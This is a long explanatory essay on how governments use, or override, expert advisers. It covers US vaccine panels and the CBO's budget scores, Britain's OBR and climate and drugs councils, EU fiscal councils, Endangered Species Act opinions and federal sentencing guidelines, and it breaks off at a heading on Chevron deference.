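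New vaccines fare worse. On 5 August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved mFLUSIVA, Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, for people aged 50 and over. The committee already recommends a yearly flu shot for nearly everyone, but Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers do not have to cover mFLUSIVA because the committee has not voted on it. A 63-year-old man with asthma, whose doctor had recommended the vaccine, found only one nearby pharmacy that stocked it, and he paid $40 for the shot.

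People on Medicare get the vaccine free because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the Medicare law. People aged 50 to 64 have no such guarantee. The insurers' trade association has promised that, until the end of 2027, its members will cover every vaccine the committee recommends, but that promise does not extend to a vaccine the committee has never considered. Eight states require insurers to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum, according to a KFF count cited by Money Talks News. Those state laws do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, whose plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through a job. Some states also bar pharmacists from giving a vaccine that the committee has not recommended.

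Insurers must start covering a vaccine in the first plan year that begins at least one year after the recommendation. Many plans run from January to December, so a short delay in voting can postpone free coverage by a year.

| CDC adopts the recommendation | One year later | Calendar-year plans must cover the vaccine from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 15 December 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

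In 2020, Congress made an exception for COVID vaccines, requiring insurers to cover them within 15 business days of a recommendation. For other vaccines, the October 2026 meeting was the last scheduled one that could have brought free coverage in 2028, but the CDC cancelled it. The next meeting is due on 24–26 February 2027. Even if the committee has enough members by then and recommends Moderna's vaccine, calendar-year plans will not have to cover it for another 22 months.

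## Budget scores and fiscal councils

A statute requires insurers to follow the American health panels, but no statute requires Congress to follow a budget forecast. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cannot block or amend a bill. But Congress has written budget rules that depend on estimates of what bills will cost, and in the Senate a bill that breaks one of them can need 60 votes out of 100 instead of a simple majority. Forecasters in Britain and the European Union have weaker procedural powers. Governments there can ignore them, but usually have to do so in public.

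### How a score gains force

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO 2026). The estimate, or score, is the difference between a forecast of federal spending and revenue if the bill passes and a forecast if it does not, called the baseline. Both forecasts usually cover ten years. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation supply the official revenue figures for tax bills.

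The two houses of Congress can set limits on spending and deficits in a budget resolution, which the president does not sign. A senator who thinks a bill breaks a limit can raise a point of order, a formal objection. If the presiding officer upholds it, the bill or the offending part is blocked unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. If no senator objects, the limit has no effect. The House can waive its own budget rules by a simple majority, so scores constrain it less.

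Scores matter most in reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. Opponents can normally hold up a Senate bill by prolonging debate, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. Reconciliation limits debate, so a simple majority can pass the bill. But the bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests, two of which depend directly on the score. Each committee's part of the bill must meet the target set by the budget resolution, and must not increase the deficit in any year after the period the resolution covers. It takes 60 votes to waive the rule or to overturn the presiding officer's ruling on it.

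In 1996 the budget resolution told the Senate Finance Committee to save $36.578 billion in 2002, but CBO estimated its savings at $35.697 billion. The shortfall was only about 2 per cent, but it exposed every provision in the committee's part of the bill that raised spending or cut taxes to challenge under the Byrd rule. Senator Trent Lott used it to remove some extra money for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The rule also explains why Congress made the 2017 cuts in personal income tax temporary, as Republicans had not found enough savings to pay for them in later years.

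Under Section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, however, the Budget Committee's estimates determine whether a bill breaks the limits, and in practice the Senate's presiding officer gets them from the committee's chairman. Chairmen have usually adopted CBO's figures. This has given CBO a good deal of real authority over what the Senate can pass, although the formal authority belongs to the chairman, who is a politician.

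### The baseline dispute of 2025

The 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans, who held 53 Senate seats, wanted to make them permanent. The law requires CBO to assume in its "current law" baseline that temporary provisions expire on schedule, so extending the tax cuts would appear as a loss of about $4 trillion in revenue over ten years, according to Brookings' *What are budget baselines*. A "current policy" baseline assumes that expiring provisions continue, so an extension shows no revenue loss. Suppose a tax brings in $100 a year now and would bring in $140 once a tax cut expires. If the cut is extended, the government collects $100 whichever baseline is used, but the extension costs $40 a year measured against current law and nothing measured against current policy.

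In April 2025 Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, announced that section 312 let him choose the baseline and that he had chosen current policy for taxes (Thomson Reuters, *Senate makes a move toward tax reform*). CBO scored the bill both ways. Its *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) gives the figures for the part written by the Finance Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives those for the whole Senate bill, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives those for the final law.

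| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Saves $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Saves $508 billion |
| Law as enacted | Adds $3.4 trillion | Saves $366 billion |

The resolution allowed the Finance Committee to add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits. Measured against current law, the committee's part of the bill exceeded that limit by about $2 trillion and would also have increased deficits after 2034, so it failed both Byrd tests. It passed both when measured against Graham's baseline. Without that baseline, Republicans would have had to find permanent savings, make the tax cuts temporary again or win 60 votes.

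John Thune, by then the majority leader, raised both objections against his own party's bill, evidently so that the presiding officer would reject them. The presiding officer answered that he had to rely on the Budget Committee on the $1.5 trillion limit, and would find no breach unless its chairman asserted one. Democrats appealed against both rulings and lost each time by 53 votes to 47 (Congressional Record, 2025). The appeals needed 60 votes to succeed, so a threshold meant to protect budget limits made it harder to overturn the rulings that let the chairman avoid them.

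Graham argued in the debate that Democratic budget chairmen had adjusted baselines in 2008 and 2022. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that no chairman had done so for a reconciliation bill. Mike Crapo, who chaired the Finance Committee, objected to a method that treats keeping taxes unchanged as an increase in the deficit. His objection is reasonable, since most people compare next year's taxes with this year's. But the Senate had already used the expiry dates to keep the later cost of the tax cuts out of the 2017 score. The new baseline excluded that cost again in 2025, so it never counted against any limit.

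Congress could repeat the manoeuvre. The 2025 law includes several new tax breaks that expire within a few years. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports CBO's estimate that making ten temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion to deficits. A chairman who follows Graham's precedent could count that as zero. Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) reports that Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator, warned in April that the change would open a Pandora's box. The June votes still followed party lines.

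The score was also supposed to trigger automatic spending cuts. Under a 2010 law, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds up the cost of each year's legislation and must order cuts to cover any net increase in the deficit. In August 2025, CBO (2025) estimated that the tax law would require cuts of $415 billion in 2026. But the 2010 law exempts Social Security and many programmes for the poor, and caps Medicare cuts at 4 per cent, so CBO found only about $165 billion available to cut.

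In November, as it had the year before, Congress reset the total to zero, this time in the law that ended a government shutdown, so OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) ordered no cuts. The report also presented the tax law as saving $1.4 trillion, measured against the administration's preferred baseline. Like a base-closure list, the cuts would have taken effect unless Congress acted, but they would have hurt people in nearly every district.

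### CBO's record and the charge of bias

Between 1983 and 2024, CBO's revenue forecasts for the coming budget year were off by an average of about 6 per cent and its spending forecasts by about 3 per cent, according to the agency's own review, CBO (2026). For 2025 it underestimated revenue by $334 billion, or about 6 per cent. More than a third of that error came from customs duties, which rose because President Trump imposed new tariffs. CBO does not try to predict such changes in policy.

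These figures test only the baseline. Scores of particular bills are much harder to check, because nobody can observe what revenue would have been if a law had not passed.

Conservatives accuse CBO of making tax cuts look too expensive. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) argues that CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue, and cites the 6 per cent average error. But that average ignores the direction of the errors, so it would be the same if half the forecasts were too high and half too low. An earlier CBO evaluation found that its revenue forecasts were slightly too high on average, mainly because it had failed to foresee recessions.

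Thune told the Senate that CBO had underestimated revenue after the 2017 tax cuts by $1.5 trillion. Much of the extra revenue came in after the pandemic, when unexpectedly high inflation raised incomes and profits and therefore tax receipts, so it is weak evidence that the tax cuts paid for themselves.

Open the Books, a group that campaigns against government waste, concedes that CBO's routine forecasts are generally accurate but accuses it of large errors on major legislation. This charge is harder to dismiss, because a major law often changes behaviour in ways that past data cannot predict. In 2010 CBO expected about 21 million people to be buying insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces by 2016, roughly twice as many as did.

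An error of that kind need not favour either party, and Democrats have complaints too. Some of them disputed CBO's 2021 estimate that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Complaints from both sides don't prove that CBO is neutral, but critics have not offered a better forecaster. The White House's economists predicted much faster growth from the 2025 law than CBO did, and none of their projections has come true so far, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. CBO (2026) estimated in February that the law would add $4.7 trillion to deficits between 2026 and 2035, after counting its effects on the economy and the extra interest on the debt.

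### Britain's budget without a forecast

British chancellors published their own economic forecasts until 2010, when George Osborne handed the task to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR publishes forecasts at least twice a year and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own limits on borrowing and debt. Its findings do not change the number of votes a budget needs in Parliament, so a chancellor with a majority can pass a budget that the OBR expects to break all of those limits.

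On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts that would eventually cost about £45 billion a year. He published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) with them, although the OBR had sent him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it. He avoided the usual forecast by presenting the package as a "growth plan" rather than a budget.

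Within a week the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from under 4 per cent to about 5 per cent. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to calm the market. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, his successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the missing forecast. Interest rates were already rising around the world, and the government was borrowing heavily to subsidize energy bills. Many pension funds had also used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, and prices fell further. *Fire Sales of Safe Assets*, a Bank of England working paper by Gabor Pinter, Emil Siriwardane and Danny Walker, attributes at least half of the fall in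 bond prices to these forced sales.

A forecast would not have made the tax cuts affordable either. It would have put official figures on the extra borrowing, which might have alarmed investors just as much. Leaving out the forecast probably did some harm of its own, because Truss's government had also just dismissed the Treasury's most senior official, and investors could reasonably conclude that it did not want to hear bad news. A compulsory forecast might have helped more before the speech, because Kwarteng would have seen the figures, known they were about to be published, and perhaps announced less.

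Labour passed the Budget Responsibility Act in 2024 to prevent a repeat. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast before announcing permanent measures that would cost at least 1 per cent of national income in any year. Kwarteng's tax cuts came to nearly 2 per cent. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must tell a House of Commons committee and prepare a forecast anyway. The Act exempts temporary measures in an emergency. It does not make the forecast binding, but it makes producing one the default, so a minister can no longer prevent a forecast by not asking for it.

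The OBR can have great influence even without such a law. In March 2025 a worse forecast wiped out the £9.9 billion margin by which Rachel Reeves, Labour's chancellor, had expected to meet her main borrowing rule. She restored the full margin by cutting planned spending, including welfare. That autumn the OBR lowered its estimate of future productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, which reduced its revenue forecast for 2029–30 by about £16 billion. Productivity growth is hard to predict, and other forecasters could reasonably have chosen a different figure. Because Reeves had promised to meet her rules according to the OBR's forecast, its judgment affected her budget as much as a large tax would.

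The relationship became strained around the November 2025 budget. On 4 November Reeves gave a speech that prepared voters for tax rises and cited weak productivity. The OBR later disclosed that on 31 October it had told the Treasury she would meet her main rule with £4.2 billion to spare even without new measures, because higher wages and prices would bring in more tax. Opponents accused her of misleading the public. She answered that £4.2 billion was too small a margin, a fair point given how much forecasts had moved that year.

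On budget day, 26 November, a website error let people read the OBR's forecast about 40 minutes before Reeves announced her measures. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chairman, resigned on 1 December. Reeves had meanwhile decided that the OBR should judge her fiscal rules only once a year, though it would still publish two forecasts. The International Monetary Fund had recommended something similar so that small revisions would not force hurried changes in policy. The change also gives the OBR fewer chances to embarrass a chancellor.

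### Comply or explain in the European Union

Most European governments have a fiscal council, an independent body that checks official forecasts and compliance with budget rules. Since 2013 EU law has required countries that use the euro to base their budgets on forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. A 2024 directive extended the requirement to have a fiscal council to all member states and gave them until the end of 2025 to write it into national law. It also requires governments to comply with some of the councils' assessments or explain within two months why they have not.

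The reform did not give councils a firm role in the EU's new budget plans, in which each government commits to limit its spending growth for four or five years. A government may ask its council for an opinion on the forecasts behind its plan, but it will not have to until 2032. Councils will therefore have the least influence when a government chooses the figures it will later be judged against.

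Ireland has had a comply-or-explain rule since 2012. If the government rejects the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's assessment of whether it has met the budget rules, the finance minister must give parliament the reasons within two months. The council is paid from a fund that does not need an annual vote, which makes it harder for a minister to cut its budget in response to criticism. These arrangements protect the council better than they restrain the government. In 2021 ministers set a limit of 5 per cent a year on spending growth, then exceeded it repeatedly while tax receipts were booming, despite the council's criticism each time.

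Spain applies the rule more widely. Its fiscal council, AIReF, sends recommendations to regional governments as well as ministries. It publishes their replies, so outsiders can see which recommendations a government has refused, though nothing requires the government's explanation to be a good one.

Hungary's council had much less protection. It began work in 2009 under György Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund economist, with a staff of about 30. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. When the council criticized the new government's budget that autumn, parliament took away its funding and staff. A new council replaced it, whose members are the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chairman appointed by the president.

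The new council has far more legal power than the old one. While public debt is above half of national income, the constitution forbids parliament to pass a budget without the council's consent, and the president may dissolve parliament if there is no budget by 31 March. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in 2011 that this could undermine parliament's control of the budget. The veto did little to restrain a government whose allies held all three posts, but the same appointees could use it against a later government. Ireland's council can only demand an explanation, but it has been a more independent critic because it kept its staff and ministers could not choose its conclusions.

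### Whether fiscal councils improve budgets

Governments that make their own budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries and found that budget balances turned out worse than forecast by an average of 0.2 per cent of national income one year ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found that euro-area governments became especially optimistic when their deficits were close to the EU's limit of 3 per cent. An optimistic forecast let them promise to comply without making cuts. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body supplied the forecasts.

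Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that EU countries with fiscal councils made more accurate budget forecasts and complied better with fiscal rules. Earlier work by Debrun and Tidiane Kinda suggests that a council's design matters. They associated better budgets with councils that were independent of politicians, assessed forecasts, monitored fiscal rules and took a visible part in public debate.

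These comparisons may overstate the councils' effect. A country whose voters and politicians already want careful budgets is more likely to create a strong council, and would probably have forecast more carefully without one. Statistical controls cannot fully correct for this because nobody measures that attitude well. The EU's requirements help somewhat, since they made reluctant governments set up councils too. But the first of these requirements followed the euro-area debt crisis, when bond investors and the European Commission were also pressing governments to borrow less, so any change in budgets afterward could have several causes.

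The evidence that fiscal councils improve forecasts is probably stronger than the evidence that they lower deficits. Taking the forecast away from a minister who gains from optimism removes an obvious source of bias, but lowering the deficit still requires the minister to raise taxes or cut spending. Counting which countries have a council can mislead on both questions, because Hungary counts as having had one since 2009, including the period after parliament dismissed its staff.

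## Duties to consult advisers and to explain a refusal

Governments can mostly reject a fiscal council's advice as long as they do so publicly. Many other laws also leave the decision with the person advised and require only that she consult experts or explain a refusal. How often decision-makers follow the advice varies widely. British ministers have repeatedly overruled their advisers on illegal drugs but have set every carbon budget at the level their climate advisers recommended. American agencies almost never go against an official opinion on endangered species, although in theory they may. Federal judges still follow sentencing guidelines in about half of cases, two decades after the guidelines stopped being binding.

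### Cannabis and the drugs council

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for Class A and the lightest for Class C. The home secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's class, but the Act does not require reasons for rejecting its advice.

Ministers moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004, as the council had recommended. Gordon Brown asked for another review soon after becoming prime minister in 2007, amid worry about stronger varieties and mental illness. The council accepted that cannabis could harm mental health, but in 2008 it advised keeping the drug in Class C. On the day the report came out, the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, announced that she would move it back to Class B. She cited uncertainty about the long-term effects of the stronger varieties and said she preferred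 to err on the side of caution. The change took effect in January 2009 and raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five.

Her reasons were not absurd, since a minister may tolerate less risk than her scientists do. But Brown had made clear before the report appeared that he wanted a stricter classification, so the consultation was unlikely to change the result.

David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, became the council's chairman soon afterwards. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He estimated that preventing one case of schizophrenia would mean stopping about 5,000 young men from ever using cannabis, and he accused Smith of distorting the research. Alan Johnson, who had replaced Smith, dismissed Nutt on 30 October, saying that nobody could both advise the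 government and campaign against its policy. Five other council members resigned within two weeks.

Johnson had a point, because ministers will confide less in an adviser who attacks their decisions. But publicity is the only sanction an advisory body has, and a minister who can dismiss its chairman for criticising a decision publicly has removed most of the deterrent to ignoring the advice.

In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. Ministers promised to respect advisers' academic freedom, not to prejudge their advice and to explain publicly any decision that went against it. In effect, the principles added a comply-or-explain rule to the duty to consult, though courts would not readily enforce it. A 2011 law weakened the council in another way by dropping the requirement that its members include people with experience in medicine, pharmacy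 and chemistry.

Having to explain a refusal has not made ministers noticeably more willing to follow advice. The council advised against banning khat, a mildly stimulating leaf, and the government banned it in 2014. The council also advised against putting nitrous oxide under the 1971 Act, partly because the penalties would be disproportionate to the harm, but the government did so in 2023, citing antisocial behaviour. Since 2008 ministers have mostly accepted the council's advice when it favoured tighter control and rejected it when it favoured less, so the duties to consult and explain do little to constrain a minister who already favours strictness.

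### Carbon budgets

The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to cap Britain's greenhouse gas emissions over successive five-year periods and to set each cap, called a carbon budget, about 12 years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of scientists, economists and business people, recommends the level. A minister who proposes a different level must publish the reasons. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the budget, although the Commons sent the sixth budget to a committee rather than debating it in full, according to ECIU's *Analysis*.

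Governments of both main parties have now set seven budgets, all at the recommended level. They came closest to refusing in 2011, when the Treasury and the business department opposed the fourth budget. David Cameron, the prime minister, overruled them but promised to review it. The review left the budget unchanged, partly because the Act allows a government to change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly.

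The seventh carbon budget limits emissions in 2038–2042 to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. Ministers told Parliament on 2 June 2026 that they agreed with the committee's figure (Hansard, 2026). Conservatives in the House of Lords pressed motions of regret, which failed, and Parliament passed the budget on 24 June, six days before the legal deadline. *Thinking through the UK's seventh carbon budget* (ekavc) gives the full sequence of events.

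Ministers have accepted all seven of the committee's proposed limits, but this is limited evidence of its authority because accepting them was easy. A minister who accepts a limit for 2040 will have left office long before then. To reject it, she would have to publish a case against her own experts now, and campaigners would probably challenge that case in court. The committee also tries to propose limits that it thinks governments can deliver, which may partly explain why none has been refused.

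Governments follow the committee less closely on policies that cut emissions, which impose costs much sooner. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts needed to meet Britain's target for 2030. The High Court ruled two successive plans unlawful, in 2022 and 2024, and ministers published a third in October 2025. ESG Today's *UK Sets Target to Reduce Carbon Emissions 87% by 2040* reported that ministers promised a plan for the seventh budget "as soon as is reasonably practicable" after Parliament's vote. Around the same time, the prime minister cut the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

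The government must also reply each year to the committee's progress report, but it does not have to agree. The committee has advised against expanding airports without a national plan to manage their capacity. Ministers have replied that Britain can reach its climate target without directly limiting the growth of flying, and they have kept approving expansion. Their reply relies on a forecast about cleaner fuels and aircraft, and nobody can check that forecast for years.

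Only a handful of MPs voted against the Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, and Reform UK also wants to abandon the target of net zero by 2050. Badenoch argues that the Act raises energy bills and ties ministers to targets whatever they cost. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who put the 2050 target into law, called the promise a catastrophic mistake. ECIU, a think-tank that supports cutting emissions, replies that dependence on fossil fuels already drives up the cost of living. The Act leaves the choice of policies to ministers, so they could look for cheaper ones without repealing it. But Badenoch is right that a government bound by a distant target will sometimes have to spend more than it would otherwise choose, and the Act was meant to have that effect. Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority, as with the Medicare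 board.

### Why agencies obey wildlife opinions

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to fund, permit or carry out anything likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species or to destroy habitat designated as critical to it. An agency whose project might affect such a species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. If the agency and the service it consults agree that harm is unlikely, an informal exchange is enough. Otherwise the service writes a biological opinion. If it finds that the project is likely to jeopardize the species, it proposes an alternative that would not, if there is one.

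The agency that proposed the project still makes the decision. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), Oregon ranchers challenged an opinion that called for keeping more water in two reservoirs to protect two kinds of fish. The government argued that the ranchers were suing the wrong body, because the opinion was only advice to the agency that ran the reservoirs. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and called the opinion's effect "virtually determinative".

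The court's reasoning depended on a permit that comes with the wildlife service's biological opinion. Killing or harming a protected animal is an offence, but the permit shields an agency from penalties for accidental harm if its project follows the opinion's conditions. If the agency ignores them, it loses that immunity and its employees risk fines and even prison. It must also give reasons for disagreeing, which usually means studying species it knows little about, and it faces serious consequences if its reasons turn out to be wrong. A biological opinion therefore changes the agency's legal position as soon as it is issued, unlike the base-closure commission's report in *Dalton v. Specter*.

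Congress added an override in 1978, after a small fish held up a dam in Tennessee. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, can exempt a project even if it will wipe out a species. Its members include the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, and an exemption takes five votes. Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency* sets out the usual steps, which include a finding that the project would jeopardize a species and that no reasonable alternative can avoid this, as well as a report and a hearing. These requirements make exemptions very rare.

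The Act also requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth became the first to use this power, asking for an exemption covering all oil and gas activity under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that environmental lawsuits threatened oil supplies during the war with Iran (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*). On 31 March the committee met for the first time in more than three decades and unanimously granted the exemption.

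The Endangered Species Committee, known as the "God Squad," took 17 minutes to exempt oil and gas operations in the Gulf from the Endangered Species Act, according to the Texas Observer's *How Trump's 'God Squad' Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas' Gulf Coast*. The two earlier exemptions were narrow and came with measures to protect the species. About 50 Rice's whales remain, all in the Gulf, and ships serving the oil industry can strike and kill them. Agencies no longer have to consult about that danger, according to Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations*. In June a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the 2025 wildlife opinion for the Gulf because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah (2026), in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the protections, and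 environmental groups are challenging the exemption in court.

### Whether a rare refusal means weak enforcement

Outside such exemptions, the wildlife services rarely block projects. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. About 6,800 were formal, and only two ended in a finding of jeopardy or of destroyed habitat. No project was stopped or extensively altered as a result. Around 1990, roughly one formal consultation in ten ended in a finding of jeopardy.

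Malcom and Li worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, and presented their results as a reply to complaints that the Act stifles development. But Li also asked why the service had "virtually ceased" to find that projects threaten a species, in a statement quoted in Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2015). One answer is that the service enforces the law weakly. It is short of staff, a finding of jeopardy risks a dispute with a more powerful department, and each project alone usually does only slight damage to a species that many projects together are destroying.

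The other answer is that developers and agencies change their plans before the service has to object. They move a road or stop work during the nesting season, and the consultation ends without a finding of jeopardy. The conclusion of a published reply to Malcom and Li is also its title, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*. If most of the Act's cost comes from these early changes, a count of blocked projects will miss it. A count of overruled experts likewise leaves out the proposals they never made.

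Evans, Malcom and Li offer better evidence in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, because they could compare the initial view of the agency proposing the work with the experts' conclusion. They studied all 24,893 consultations that the marine service recorded from 2000 to 2017. The agency and the experts agreed on the likely effects in 79 per cent of them. Where they disagreed, the agency had underestimated the harm in 71 per cent of cases. The experts therefore expected more harm than the agency did in about 15 per cent of all consultations, which is a real effect even though this service also seldom found jeopardy.

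Blocked projects are probably rare mostly because agencies adjust their plans early. The law gives them strong reasons to settle, and the Gulf case also supports this explanation. Environmental lawyers say the Act never stopped drilling there, yet Hegseth pursued an unprecedented exemption, which suggests that the conditions and lawsuits were a burden to someone. But early adjustment does not easily explain why jeopardy findings fell from one in ten to almost none. Part of the fall seems to reflect the service's reluctance to find jeopardy at all, and an agency that knows the service will never do so has less reason to offer changes.

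### Sentencing guidelines before and after *Booker*

In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose members include federal judges, to make sentences for similar crimes more alike. Its guidelines assign each offence a level from 1 to 43 and put the offender's record into one of six categories. A table then gives a range in months for each combination. A first offender at level 20 faces 33 to 41 months. Judges had to stay within the range unless a case had a feature the commission had not adequately considered.

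*United States v. Booker* (2005) ended judges' obligation to follow the federal sentencing guidelines. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence of 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, for which the guidelines allowed at most 262 months. The judge decided that he had also handled another 566 grams, which raised the guideline range, and sentenced him to 360 months. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to trial by jury because a fact that no jury had found raised the maximum sentence. The Court made the guidelines advisory instead of requiring juries to find such facts.

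Judges must still calculate the range, consider it and explain any sentence outside it. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. Since *Gall v. United States* (2007), they have also had to give more latitude to judges who sentence outside it. The commission's *Report on the Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker* (2012) compares four periods.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Drug trafficking: within range | Firearms: within range |
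|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 – April 2003 | Binding, lenient review on appeal | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| May 2003 – June 2004 | Binding, strict review on appeal | 63.3% | 79.7% |
| January 2005 – December 2007 | Advisory | 53.7% | 70.6% |
| December 2007 – September 2011 | Advisory, more latitude after *Gall* | 47.8% | 62.9% |

*Booker* immediately cut compliance with the guidelines by 9 or 10 percentage points compared with the strict period just before it, and the fall reached about 16 points after *Gall*. The immediate fall was only 2 to 5 points compared with the longer, more lenient period before 2003. Binding force therefore had some effect, but how closely appeal courts reviewed departures seems to have mattered about as much. Compliance had risen by 5 to 8 points when Congress tightened that review in 2003 without changing the guidelines' binding status.

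The estimate is uncertain, partly because the strict period lasted only 14 months. Sentences below the range also count as departures when prosecutors request them, usually to reward a defendant's help. But judges acting without such a request account for most of the fall after 2004. In firearms cases, the share of sentences that judges set below the range on their own initiative rose from 6.5 to 21.1 per cent. Earlier figures are not comparable because the commission used to attribute many of the prosecutors' reductions to judges, as its *Statistical Analysis of Federal Sentencing Data* (2012) explains.

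The mix of crimes distorts the totals still more. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's latest *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* reports that 51.5 per cent of all sentences fell within the range in fiscal year 2025, up from 42.4 per cent two years earlier. But immigration cases made up 38 per cent of the total, and judges stayed within the range in 70 per cent of them, compared with 29 per cent of drug trafficking cases. Without immigration cases, the share would have been about 40 per cent.

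The guidelines also influence sentences outside the range. Average sentences for most crimes have continued to rise and fall with the bottom of the range, presumably because judges still start from the range when they depart from it. *Booker* mainly made sentencing less uniform. The commission reported that judges gave below-range sentences on their own initiative in under 10 per cent of cases in some districts and over 40 per cent in others (U.S. Sentencing Commission). Within some districts, the rates of judges with similar caseloads differed by 30 percentage points or more, so a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge heard the case.

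Some departures had good reasons, though. Judges departed most often in cases of receiving, sharing or possessing child pornography, where the average guideline minimum had more than tripled between the first and last of the four periods. Much of that increase came from Congress ordering harsher penalties, not from the commission's study of past sentences. Judges who departed in these cases were arguably resisting the legislature more than the experts. Binding guidelines would have prevented these departures as well as the arbitrary ones.

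### When reasons constrain and when they become boilerplate

The commission also counts the reasons judges give, and its figures for 2025 show how easily these become formulaic. When judges went above the range on grounds outside the guidelines, they cited the seriousness of the offence, respect for the law and just punishment in 84 per cent of cases. They gave the same reason in 46 per cent of the cases in which they went below it. Deterrence was also among the three most common reasons in both directions. Because judges use the same reasons for longer and shorter sentences, the reasons don't explain why a judge went up or down. The phrases come from the sentencing statute and judges tick them on a form, though they may say much more in court.

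Stock explanations are more likely when officials must explain many decisions, since nobody writes new reasons for each of 20,000 criminal sentences. But even a single public explanation restrains a minister only if the public would object to the refusal. Smith explained her cannabis decision once, to the whole country, and it did her little political harm. She appealed to caution, which no experiment could refute, and many voters agreed with her.

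A duty to explain has more effect when someone can test the explanation and act on a bad one. The sentencing commission recognized this in 2012, when it asked Congress to require fuller justification for sentences further from the guideline range and closer review on appeal, but Congress did neither. An agency that rejects a biological opinion has to dispute specific claims about a particular species, and its officials risk penalties if it is wrong. Few agencies try, and most change the project instead.

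That kind of pressure can also make people follow bad advice. An official who faces prison for wrongly rejecting an opinion, but no penalty for wrongly accepting one, will accept an opinion she has good reason to doubt. The ranchers in *Bennett* complained of this, claiming that no evidence supported the water levels the service wanted. The Supreme Court let them challenge the opinion directly, so that someone other than the threatened agency could also test the experts' reasons.

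## Judicial deference to agencies, from Chevron to Loper Bright

In *Bennett v. Spear* the ranchers won the right to challenge the wildlife service's conclusions in court. Many such cases depend on the meaning of an unclear phrase in a statute. For example, Congress requires a licence for any medicine that is a "protein" but has never defined the word, so either the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a judge has to decide what it means. From 1984 to 2024 federal courts had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Since then they have had to find the best reading themselves and treat the agency's view as advice.

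### The *Chevron* rule

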